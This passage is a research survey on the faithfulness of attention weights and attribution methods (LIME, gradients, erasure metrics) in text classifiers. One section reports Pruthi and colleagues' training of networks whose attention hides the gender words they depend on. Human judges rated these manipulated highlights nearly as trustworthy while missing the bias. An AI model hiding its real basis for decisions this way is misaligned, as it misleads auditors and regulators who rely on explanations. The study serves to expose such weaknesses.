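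A weak correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. But those two measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with the LSTM's attention. Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words equally, so it can be low because the measures rank the many unimportant words differently, even if attention ranks the few decisive words correctly.

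Their other experiments changed the weights but not the vectors. Shuffling the weights often made little difference, even when one weight had been very large. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in the output over 100 shuffles was 0.006. They also searched for very different weights that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. This search produced the highlight on "was", and for many texts it found weights almost as far from the originals as possible.

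Moving the attention did change the output for hospital records in which the classifier predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are unmistakable signs of the disease. In most other cases, the output layer could evidently get the same answer from many different positions. This undermines the claim that where the attention fell determined the prediction. But the shuffles and searches never removed a word from a text, so they don't show whether the prediction depended on "waste".

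### Erasing until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker requirement that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The tasks were topic classification and review ratings, with five or ten classes.

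Zeroing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one. However, in recurrent models that apply attention to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same predicted class after either change. Repeated evidence probably explains some of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each identify the topic.

Serrano and Smith then zeroed the weights one after another until the model's decision changed. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, by the product of the two, and at random. A good order should change the decision after few removals. The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the two gradient-based orders. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered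 texts where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

The encoder made a large difference here too. Recurrent models often kept their decision until most of the vectors had been removed. Models whose encoder combined only neighbouring words changed their decision much sooner, and models with no encoder changed it even sooner. In the models with no encoder, attention generally ranked the vectors about as well as gradients, or better. So attention is a reasonable guide in a network that doesn't mix words before the attention layer, but few accurate text classifiers work that way.

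### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, but not the evidence from attention weights inserted by hand, because a network learns its attention layer together with its other parts. They proposed four tests, all for recurrent networks that sort text into two classes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by giving every position the same weight. On IMDb, F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, and on two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the news datasets, since attention weights can hardly explain much about a classifier that does almost as well without them. They then trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It was fairly stable on film reviews from SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so very different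 weights for those patients are less remarkable than they had seemed.

They also trained whole networks to imitate the original output while attending elsewhere, minimising this loss:

loss = difference in output − λ × difference in attention

Such networks exist. On IMDb, one had an F1 of 0.905 even though its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But for most datasets, shifting attention equally far changed the output more in a trained network than when the weights were inserted by hand, so the hand-inserted weights had exaggerated how easily attention can change without changing the output.

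The remaining test used the weights to guide a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

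The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. This is evidence that they mark words useful for predicting the label, but the LSTM may have used other words. The poor results in the last row are also hard to interpret, because an LSTM can attend to "the" and still receive information about "dull" from the next position, whereas the simple network would receive only "the".

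Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on the kind of explanation one wants. They see no problem with other accounts of a prediction existing if a plausible one is enough, but they accept that the alternative attention weights they trained are a reason for caution if the explanation has to be faithful.

### Attention that hides the words a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep their attention away from words that they needed. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

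penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on the designated words)

In one task, the network had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, and the designated words revealed the person's gender. In another, it had to identify the person's gender in biographies labelled according to their pronouns. In a third, each SST film review was paired with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and all the words in the review were designated. The percentages below are for λ = 0.1.

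| Network and task | Accuracy without the designated words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on those words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on those words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
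| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| BERT, film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |

All the networks except the LSTM on film reviews stayed accurate with almost no attention on the words they needed. To find out how, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on gender words to exactly zero. The LSTM still identified the gender correctly over 99% of the time, so the information had moved to other positions. The accuracy of a network without an encoder fell to about 50%, because that network had compensated for the tiny weights by making the vectors for those words longer.

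Three graduate students then judged highlights from occupation classifiers that all relied on gender. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention, and 0% when they came from manipulated attention. Yet they rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4).

A low weight therefore does not prove that a classifier ignored a word, which matters if a company offers attention maps to a regulator as evidence of fairness. However, these networks were specifically trained to hide the words. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which the answer depends on one small segment of the input. They found that training can produce accurate networks whose attention fails to identify that segment, even when the networks are not trained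 to hide it.

### Scaling attention by word

If mixing is the problem, adding information about individual words might help. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiply each weighted vector by a number s that depends only on the word and not on its context:

c = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢhᵢ

The network learns s during training. In the simplest version, it learns one multiplier for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's input vector by it and adds up the entries. Another version learns a separate multiplier for every entry, and a third passes the scaled entries through a small filter.

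Chrysostomou and Aletras removed the highest-ranked word from each text and counted how often the predicted class changed. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they deleted the word itself. The table shows averages over five datasets and five encoders for dot-product attention, one common way of computing the scores.

| Words ranked by | Decisions changed without scaling | Decisions changed with scaling |
|---|---|---|
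| Attention weight | 5.4% | 4.3–4.8% |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 6.9% | 10.9–12.2% |
| Weight × gradient | 8.2% | 11.3–12.6% |

Scaling improved both gradient-based rankings but slightly worsened the plain attention ranking. The formula suggests this is because ranking by α alone leaves out the separate factor s, whereas the gradient with respect to αᵢ is proportional to sᵢ. The experiment therefore supports using the gradients of a scaled network, but not reading its attention weights directly. Scaling mostly preserved accuracy, although one version lowered BERT's F1 on SST from 0.91 to 0.85.

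### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think much of this effort is misdirected. The usual aim is to tell a developer which input words mattered to a prediction, and attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients exist for that purpose. They cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention describes one point along the way. Researchers even judge attention by its agreement with gradients, when they could use the gradients themselves. Attention takes slightly less computation to obtain, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

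This argument is persuasive for that aim, though it doesn't establish that any particular attribution method is faithful. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods give unreliable results. They also allow that attention may have other uses, such as studying what the mechanism does or helping people finish a task faster. Attention can also be used to propose a rationale for a separate predictor to work from, as Jain and colleagues do in their select-then-predict model.

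They also warn that results from single-text classification may not carry over to tasks such as translation, which depend more on attention. Pruthi and colleagues provide some evidence from English–German translation. Giving all words equal weight lowered their system's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 18.5. But the penalty cut attention on the corresponding source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and lowered BLEU by only 0.7 points. Attention can thus be important to a system's performance and still be easy to redirect.

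### What is known about transformers

BERT is a transformer, a network built from many layers of attention. The version that Pruthi and colleagues used has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights, so there is no single set of weights to read. Each layer after the first also works on vectors that already mix information from different words. Serrano and Smith explicitly left the question open for such networks.

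The BERT results above only partly fill this gap. Chrysostomou and Aletras added an attention layer on top of BERT and did not test BERT's own heads. Pruthi and colleagues manipulated BERT's heads, but only the attention from the special classification token. They also blocked the exchange of information between the designated words and the rest, and the manipulation still worked, so that exchange can't explain its success.

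*Order in the Court*, a 2021 paper on disagreement between explanation methods, mentions corrections to raw attention weights in transformers, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a finding that attention in transformers follows syntactic structure, and treats it as evidence against Jain and Wallace. Weights that follow syntax are meaningful, but that doesn't show which words a particular prediction depended on.

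Two papers report mismatches between attention and behaviour in large language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of text inserted into a model's input. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The comparison uses only 36 matched cases. Both papers average the weights over heads, which could hide a single head that tracks the effect.

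## Which attribution methods extract the best-scoring rationales?

LIME extracted the best-scoring rationales in ERASER's comparison. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the tokens of each text by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random. They computed AOPC scores for all four rankings on the same classifier, so the differences within a dataset come from the rankings. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency for the five datasets on which the classifier used BERT.

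| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

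LIME scores best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets, and on FEVER its comprehensiveness is more than three times that of gradients. Attention is often no better than random scores. On FEVER its comprehensiveness is only 0.003 higher and its sufficiency is identical, and on MultiRC and CoS-E its lead in comprehensiveness is below 0.01. DeYoung and colleagues did not report how much the random scores varied between runs, so gaps this small can't establish which is better. Gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness on every dataset, but their sufficiency is slightly worse than random on FEVER and CoS-E.

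On Movie Reviews, all three methods find words that support the prediction, since their sufficiency scores are around 0.1 and the random score is 0.330. But LIME's advantage over attention is only 0.004, which is too small to mean much. The two datasets missing from the table, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, give even less basis for ranking the methods, because the classifiers performed poorly on them and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.046.

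The methods rank differently when scored by overlap with human highlights. On Movie Reviews, attention had the highest AUPRC (0.417), followed by gradients (0.385) and LIME (0.280), with random scores at 0.259. LIME, which had the best erasure scores, therefore matched the annotators least of the three methods. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention generally agrees better with people, but on FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME led on both overlap and erasure.

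Attention's most striking result, an AUPRC of 0.506 on Evidence Inference, may be an artefact of tied scores. Random scores reached 0.014 and gradients 0.016. If every token in a text had the same score, some software would draw the precision-recall curve as a straight line, and the area under it would be about (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507. Attention spread thinly over thousands of tokens could produce many ties.

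### A comparison that gradients won

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ranked the attribution methods differently in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which combines only neighbouring words, on each of three datasets: e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They trained every network five times from different random seeds.

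Atanasova and colleagues tested three methods that use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network. A token's gradient is a list of numbers, so they tried two ways of reducing it to one score: the average of the list and its length as a vector. They also tested three methods that alter the text: LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the output. Shapley sampling estimates the average effect of adding a word to many different combinations of the other words.

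They judged each method by five criteria:

- agreement with human highlights;
- faithfulness, measured by masking tokens;
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence;
- whether networks that process a text similarly get similar scores for it;
- whether texts that one network processes similarly get similar scores.

A gradient method had the best or second-best average over these criteria in all nine combinations of task and network. But a method can have a high average and still do badly on faithfulness, the criterion that matters here. For the CNN on tweets, LIME had the best average of all the methods but the worst faithfulness score, worse even than random.

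To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the most important, and recorded how well the classifier still performed. They summarised the resulting curve in one number, for which lower is better. These are the results for BERT:

| Tokens ranked by | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
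| Gradient × input (length) | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input (average) | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows come from the same gradients. Averaging the gradients produces rationales that score about as well as chance on e-SNLI and tweets, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. So a claim that gradients are faithful or unfaithful is incomplete without the rule used to turn them into token scores.

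On Movie Reviews, no method clearly beat random scores. The best one was ahead by 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 9 across seeds. The LSTM's values there look much better, at around 36 for the gradient methods, but the paper gives only one random figure per dataset for all three networks. The LSTM also had less performance to lose, since its F1 was 0.567, compared with 0.856 for BERT.

It is hard to say why LIME did so much worse here than in ERASER, because neither study varied one possible cause while holding the others fixed. The length of the texts can't be the whole explanation, since LIME led on film reviews in ERASER but trailed on them here. Another possible reason is that ERASER tracks the probability of the predicted class, whereas Atanasova and colleagues tracked how often the classifier was right. If a classifier gets a review wrong, masking the words that misled it can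 improve its performance, so the second test can penalize a method for finding those words.

Gradients take less computation than LIME or Shapley sampling. For BERT on film reviews, LIME needed about 750 times as much as a plain gradient, and Shapley sampling needed even more.

### Texts from new domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected rationales to become less faithful when a classifier is used on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on, such as film reviews instead of restaurant reviews. They trained BERT on one of six datasets and tested it on text from the same dataset and from two others. The datasets were SST, IMDb, Yelp and three sets of Amazon reviews, which covered music, groceries and musical instruments.

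They compared five attribution methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient ("scaled attention"), gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input. They normalised the scores against an empty text, as Carton and colleagues had proposed.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the scores often improved on unfamiliar texts. The table gives the comprehensiveness of rationales for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews.

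| Tested on | Random | Attention | DeepLift | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDb | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness is 0.04 above the random baseline on Yelp, SST and IMDb. Its score rises from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDb, but the random scores rise by the same amounts, so the increase does not indicate a gain in faithfulness. Presumably the classifier's confidence is more fragile on unfamiliar text, so removing almost any words lowers it. Normalisation did not correct for this, so a study of new domains needs a random baseline even if it normalises its scores.

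In some cases, random rationales scored higher than those from some attribution methods. When a classifier trained on musical instrument data was tested on grocery data, random rationales had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift, 0.22 for attention and 0.51 for scaled attention. Scaled attention had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all 18 combinations of training and test data, although its lead was sometimes small. The study did not include LIME.

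Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested two select-then-predict models in new domains. HardKuma trains its selector and predictor together. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues, uses an attribution method to choose the words, then trains a separate predictor on those words alone. In 9 of 12 new-domain tests, HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of a full-text LSTM. FRESH matched a full-text BERT in 5 of 12 when it used the best attribution methods. With only five runs per model, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equal performance. HardKuma's comparison was also easier, because the LSTM was less accurate than BERT.

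Some large failures are not visible in the averages. With scaled attention, FRESH trained on SST and tested on Yelp had an F1 of 88.1, compared with 87.9 for the full-text model. But when it was trained on Yelp and tested on SST, its F1 was 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

Chrysostomou and Aletras found no consistent relationship between an attribution method's erasure scores and how useful its chosen words were to FRESH. For the Yelp classifier on SST, the correlation was −0.67 for both scores. Each correlation covers only a handful of methods, so most were unlikely to reach significance, but good erasure scores still did not reliably indicate which words a new predictor could learn from.

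### Methods that resemble the test

LIME has an advantage in erasure tests because it alters a text by removing words, as the tests do. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a token's representation, which may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing the whole word.

LIME has faults that these tests can't detect. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI* that its scores need not add up to the model's output. An AOPC score uses only the order in which LIME ranks the tokens, so this fault doesn't affect it.

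Occlusion is an extreme case of this resemblance because it removes each word in turn and ranks the words by the effect. So no other method can do better on average on a test that removes the most important word and checks whether the decision changes. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and ask why anyone who trusts such a test would use a different method. One answer is that the test is too narrow for texts in which several words carry the same evidence.

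Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid that weakness by removing several words, but a program can optimise them too, because calculating either score requires only the text, the ranking and the classifier, all of which a ranking method has. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already used search to optimise the two scores directly. Zhou and Shah did so with beam search, which Edin and colleagues later used to find the limits of AOPC. Zhou and Shah looked for the word ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and tested their search on SST sentences, which average 19 words, with a RoBERTa classifier.

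| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and LIME came second. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence when it kept 100 candidate orders at each step, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. When it kept only one, it took 0.38 seconds and still scored better than LIME.

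Zhou and Shah ran several checks on whether the search does well only by exploiting quirks of the formula or the classifier. One measured the share of words that must be removed before the classifier's decision changes, and the search again did best, at 25.2% against LIME's 28.1%. They also added random noise to every method's ranking, reasoning that a ranking built on lucky deletions should worsen quickly. The search worsened slightly faster than the other methods on some measures but stayed ahead on comprehensiveness.

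Their most informative check measured how well each method found planted words, instead of relying on erasure scores. They gave the sentences random labels, so the original words no longer predicted anything, and then planted words that indicated each label. A classifier that did well on this data had to use the planted words, so a good method should rank them highest. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted.

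| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, for both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| A sentence, for one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| A sentence, for both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Replaced words, for both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The search did best when only one label had a planted sentence, because deleting that sentence turns the text into an ordinary example of the other label. It no longer led when both labels had planted evidence. In the replacement test, for example, "a" indicated one label and "the" the other. Deleting "the" does not produce "a", so no deletion creates an example of the other label. In the third test, gradients recovered slightly more of the planted sentences than the search did, even though they had by far the worst erasure scores of any real method.

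### What is left for the metric to evaluate?

Zhou and Shah conclude that people who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search. They also observe that any attribution method can be turned into a metric by scoring other methods on how closely they match its output. The method would then score best on its own metric, which would not show that it is any good. High erasure scores have a milder form of the same problem, since they mainly show that a method agrees with one definition of importance.

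For someone who accepts that definition, the scores can still show how closely a method that needs little computation approximates a search that needs much more. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency was 0.649 for LIME, about 90% of the search's 0.720. The scores can also reveal when a ranking is no better than chance, as they did for attention on FEVER. But beating LIME by a small margin does not show that a new method is more faithful, especially if a simple search beats both.

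Settling that question requires evidence from outside the metric, which is scarce. Planted evidence provides a known answer, but only for artificial patterns that researchers can induce. Zhou and Shah would prefer to test whether explanations have a practical benefit, such as helping developers find a spurious pattern or auditors detect unfairness, but they cite several studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations do. Such a benefit would not establish that explanations are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's heat maps illustrate.

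### Generative models

The comparisons so far concern classifiers. A generative language model produces text one token at a time, and each new token requires its own set of importance scores. This multiplies the computation required by methods that run the model repeatedly. Outsiders also cannot compute gradients when a company offers access to a model's outputs but not its parameters.

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) compared seven attribution methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and three versions of attention. It tested them on three GPT and three OPT models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. In one of the three tasks, the prompt mentions Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence, and then leads up to the name of Japan's capital. In the other two, the models answer questions about short stories and continue biographies from Wikipedia. To score the methods, Zhao and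 Shan adapted the soft tests from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), because the probability of a particular next token proved too sensitive to small changes.

They made a new comparison because nobody knew whether methods tested on classifiers remain faithful when a model generates text. They also cite Atanasova and colleagues, who found that no method performs best across all models and tasks, and argue that each model and task needs its own comparison. LIME's lead in ERASER is therefore a poor reason to choose it for a generative model without testing it on that model first.

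Zhao and Shan's own method, ReAGent, starts with random importance scores and improves them in rounds:

1. It picks 30% of the tokens at random and replaces them with words that RoBERTa considers likely in that position.
2. It measures how far the probability of the model's next token falls.
3. After a large fall, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the rest.
4. It stops once the model still ranks the original next token among its top three after the least important 70% of the prompt has been replaced.

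They report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than the seven alternatives. But like LIME, it computes its scores by altering the input and measuring how the output changes, so its similarity to the test may raise its results. It resembles the test less closely than LIME does in ERASER, because ReAGent substitutes plausible words while the soft test sets parts of each token's representation to zero.

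Newer methods for transformers have also outscored older ones in at least one comparison on classifiers. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), DecompX and ALTI, which trace each token's contribution through the layers of the network, had the best normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Unlike LIME and ReAGent, they do not compute attributions by deleting or replacing words, so they are less likely to have scored well because they resemble the test.

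## Are the scores valid when erasure leaves text unlike the training data?

Most classifiers learn from whole texts, but erasure tests measure their confidence on texts with missing words. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is dull and the acting is worse" as negative, and the rationale consists of "dull" and "worse". The comprehensiveness test gives the classifier "The plot is and the acting is", and the sufficiency test gives it "dull worse". Both inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the classifier's training data, and neural networks can respond erratically to such inputs. If removing the rationale lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.60, the missing evidence may cause only part of the drop, and the strangeness of the remaining text may cause the rest.

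If strange text lowers the model's confidence, it makes comprehensiveness look better than it should and sufficiency look worse. The effect is probably larger for sufficiency, because with ERASER's five rationale lengths that test removes between 50% and 99% of the tokens, while the comprehensiveness test removes between 1% and 50%. A random baseline corrects for some of this, because removing random words also leaves strange text. But a string of adjectives and a string of articles are strange in different ways, so the effects on the rationale's score and the baseline's score may not cancel out.

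### What caused the fall?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that this objection is not strong enough as it stands. For a single trained model, they see no ambiguity about what caused the fall in confidence, because the test only removed words. If the classifier had been trained on such fragments, its confidence might have stayed high, but it would have been a different classifier.

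Hase and colleagues argue that people who are told a rationale contains the "important" words expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But the training data do little to determine how the classifier responds to text unlike them. That response, and therefore the scores, depends more on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies it has regardless of those examples. People don't expect an explanation to reflect the seed or the prior, so Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

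Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test whether a word matters, a researcher replaces it with MASK, a placeholder token. Every test therefore compares the model's prediction for the word with its prediction for MASK alone, although MASK never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs with different seeds produce models that both give "delightful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives MASK 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The comprehensiveness of "delightful" is then 0.05 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

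Hase and colleagues' argument depends on an assumption they do not test about what people expect from an explanation. They also acknowledge that random seeds affect predictions for ordinary texts, so the problem is a matter of degree. Someone who wants to know how a deployed classifier reacts to garbled text could accept the scores as they are.

### Five ways to remove a token

Removing a token always leaves something in its place, even if it is only a gap, and some replacements may be less strange to a classifier than others. Hase and colleagues compared five methods:

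- An attention mask leaves the token in the input but makes the network ignore it, so the other tokens keep their positions.
- The MASK token takes the place of each removed token.
- Deletion closes the gap and makes the text shorter.
- A zero vector replaces the list of numbers that represents the token.
- Marginalising fills the gaps with words that BERT considers likely and averages the classifier's predictions over several completed texts.

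They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets: SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, and SST-2, a two-class version of SST. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since every method removed tokens at random and in the same proportions, they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the method left text less like the training data.

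The attention mask and the MASK token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by as much as 5.48 percentage points, for RoBERTa on SNLI. BERT and RoBERTa both learn to predict masked words during pretraining, which may explain why the MASK token disturbs them less. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points behind the MASK token, and marginalising was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

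The result for marginalising is surprising, because it gives the classifier the most natural text. One possible reason is that a plausible filler can add new evidence, for example if BERT replaces "dull" with "great". Hase and colleagues also used the majority prediction from ten random selections of tokens per text for the other four methods, but only one selection for marginalising because it took so much computation. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single prediction, so the poor result is weak evidence that the filled-in texts were less like the training data.

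Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the MASK token for ordinary classifiers, but researchers have not settled on either. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masks because deleting tokens would change the positions of the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses MASK tokens, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace.

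The choice between deleting words and masking them doesn't always matter. Kamp and colleagues tried both on the words outside human highlights and got similar sufficiency scores for all four of their networks. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, which have no MASK token, they used a random vector instead.

However, the choice between deleting and replacing tokens can matter a great deal for attribution methods, even with a random baseline. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty kept the top-ranked 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts, filtering out tokens that indicate a label. They counted how often the rationale preserved the prediction better than a random selection of the same size, so 50% is chance. The table shows three results for rationales from attention.

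| Model and dataset | Wins against random selections, deletion | Wins against random selections, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks faithful when the other tokens are deleted but worse than chance when they are replaced. The shift goes the other way on IMDb, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Changing the removal method moved the result across that threshold in 5 of 28 model-dataset combinations, so most conclusions did not change. They recommend reporting both methods and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty.

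### Training on partial texts

Hase and colleagues consider the choice of removal method less important than the classifier's training. Their remedy is to show the classifier partial texts while it learns, so that the test inputs are no longer unfamiliar. They call this counterfactual training, and it is one version of partial-input training. For each batch of training texts, the procedure has four steps:

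1. Choose at random, for each text, whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
2. Choose the tokens to keep at random and remove the rest.
3. Give the shortened copy the same label as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, which doubles the size of the batch.

This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, with the largest loss on Evidence Inference (1.46 points) and no loss on FEVER. When the researchers removed random tokens from SNLI texts, the new classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared, although the zero vector was still 2.23 points worse than the attention mask when 80% of the tokens were missing.

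The erasure scores also changed. Hase and colleagues compared several ways of finding rationales, most of them limited to about 1,000 passes through the classifier per rationale. Random search tries random rationales of the required length and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search starts from ten random rationales and repeatedly swaps words, keeping a swap only if it improves the score. The table gives results for three of the datasets, where "ordinary" and "partial" refer to how the classifier was trained.

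| Dataset | Rationale from | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, partial | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| SNLI | Random search | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| SNLI | Parallel local search | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| BoolQ | Random search | 0.56 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
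| BoolQ | Parallel local search | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| MultiRC | Random search | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| MultiRC | Parallel local search | 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24.16 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency became 16.92 points worse on SNLI but changed little elsewhere. Hase and colleagues think the scores of ordinary classifiers are easier to optimise because a search among unfamiliar texts can more easily find one that pushes the confidence close to 0 or 1. The SNLI result fits this account, since a classifier that has learned how little a few words reveal about a pair of sentences should rarely be certain when it receives only those words.

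However, the new training may also change which words the classifier relies on. If it has to classify reviews from a random tenth of their words, it can't depend on a single word such as "dull" and may learn to use every hint of disappointment. Comprehensiveness would then fall because the classifier really does rely on more of the text. The drop on BoolQ therefore shows that the score depends heavily on how the classifier was trained, but it doesn't show how much of the original 0.56 was spurious.

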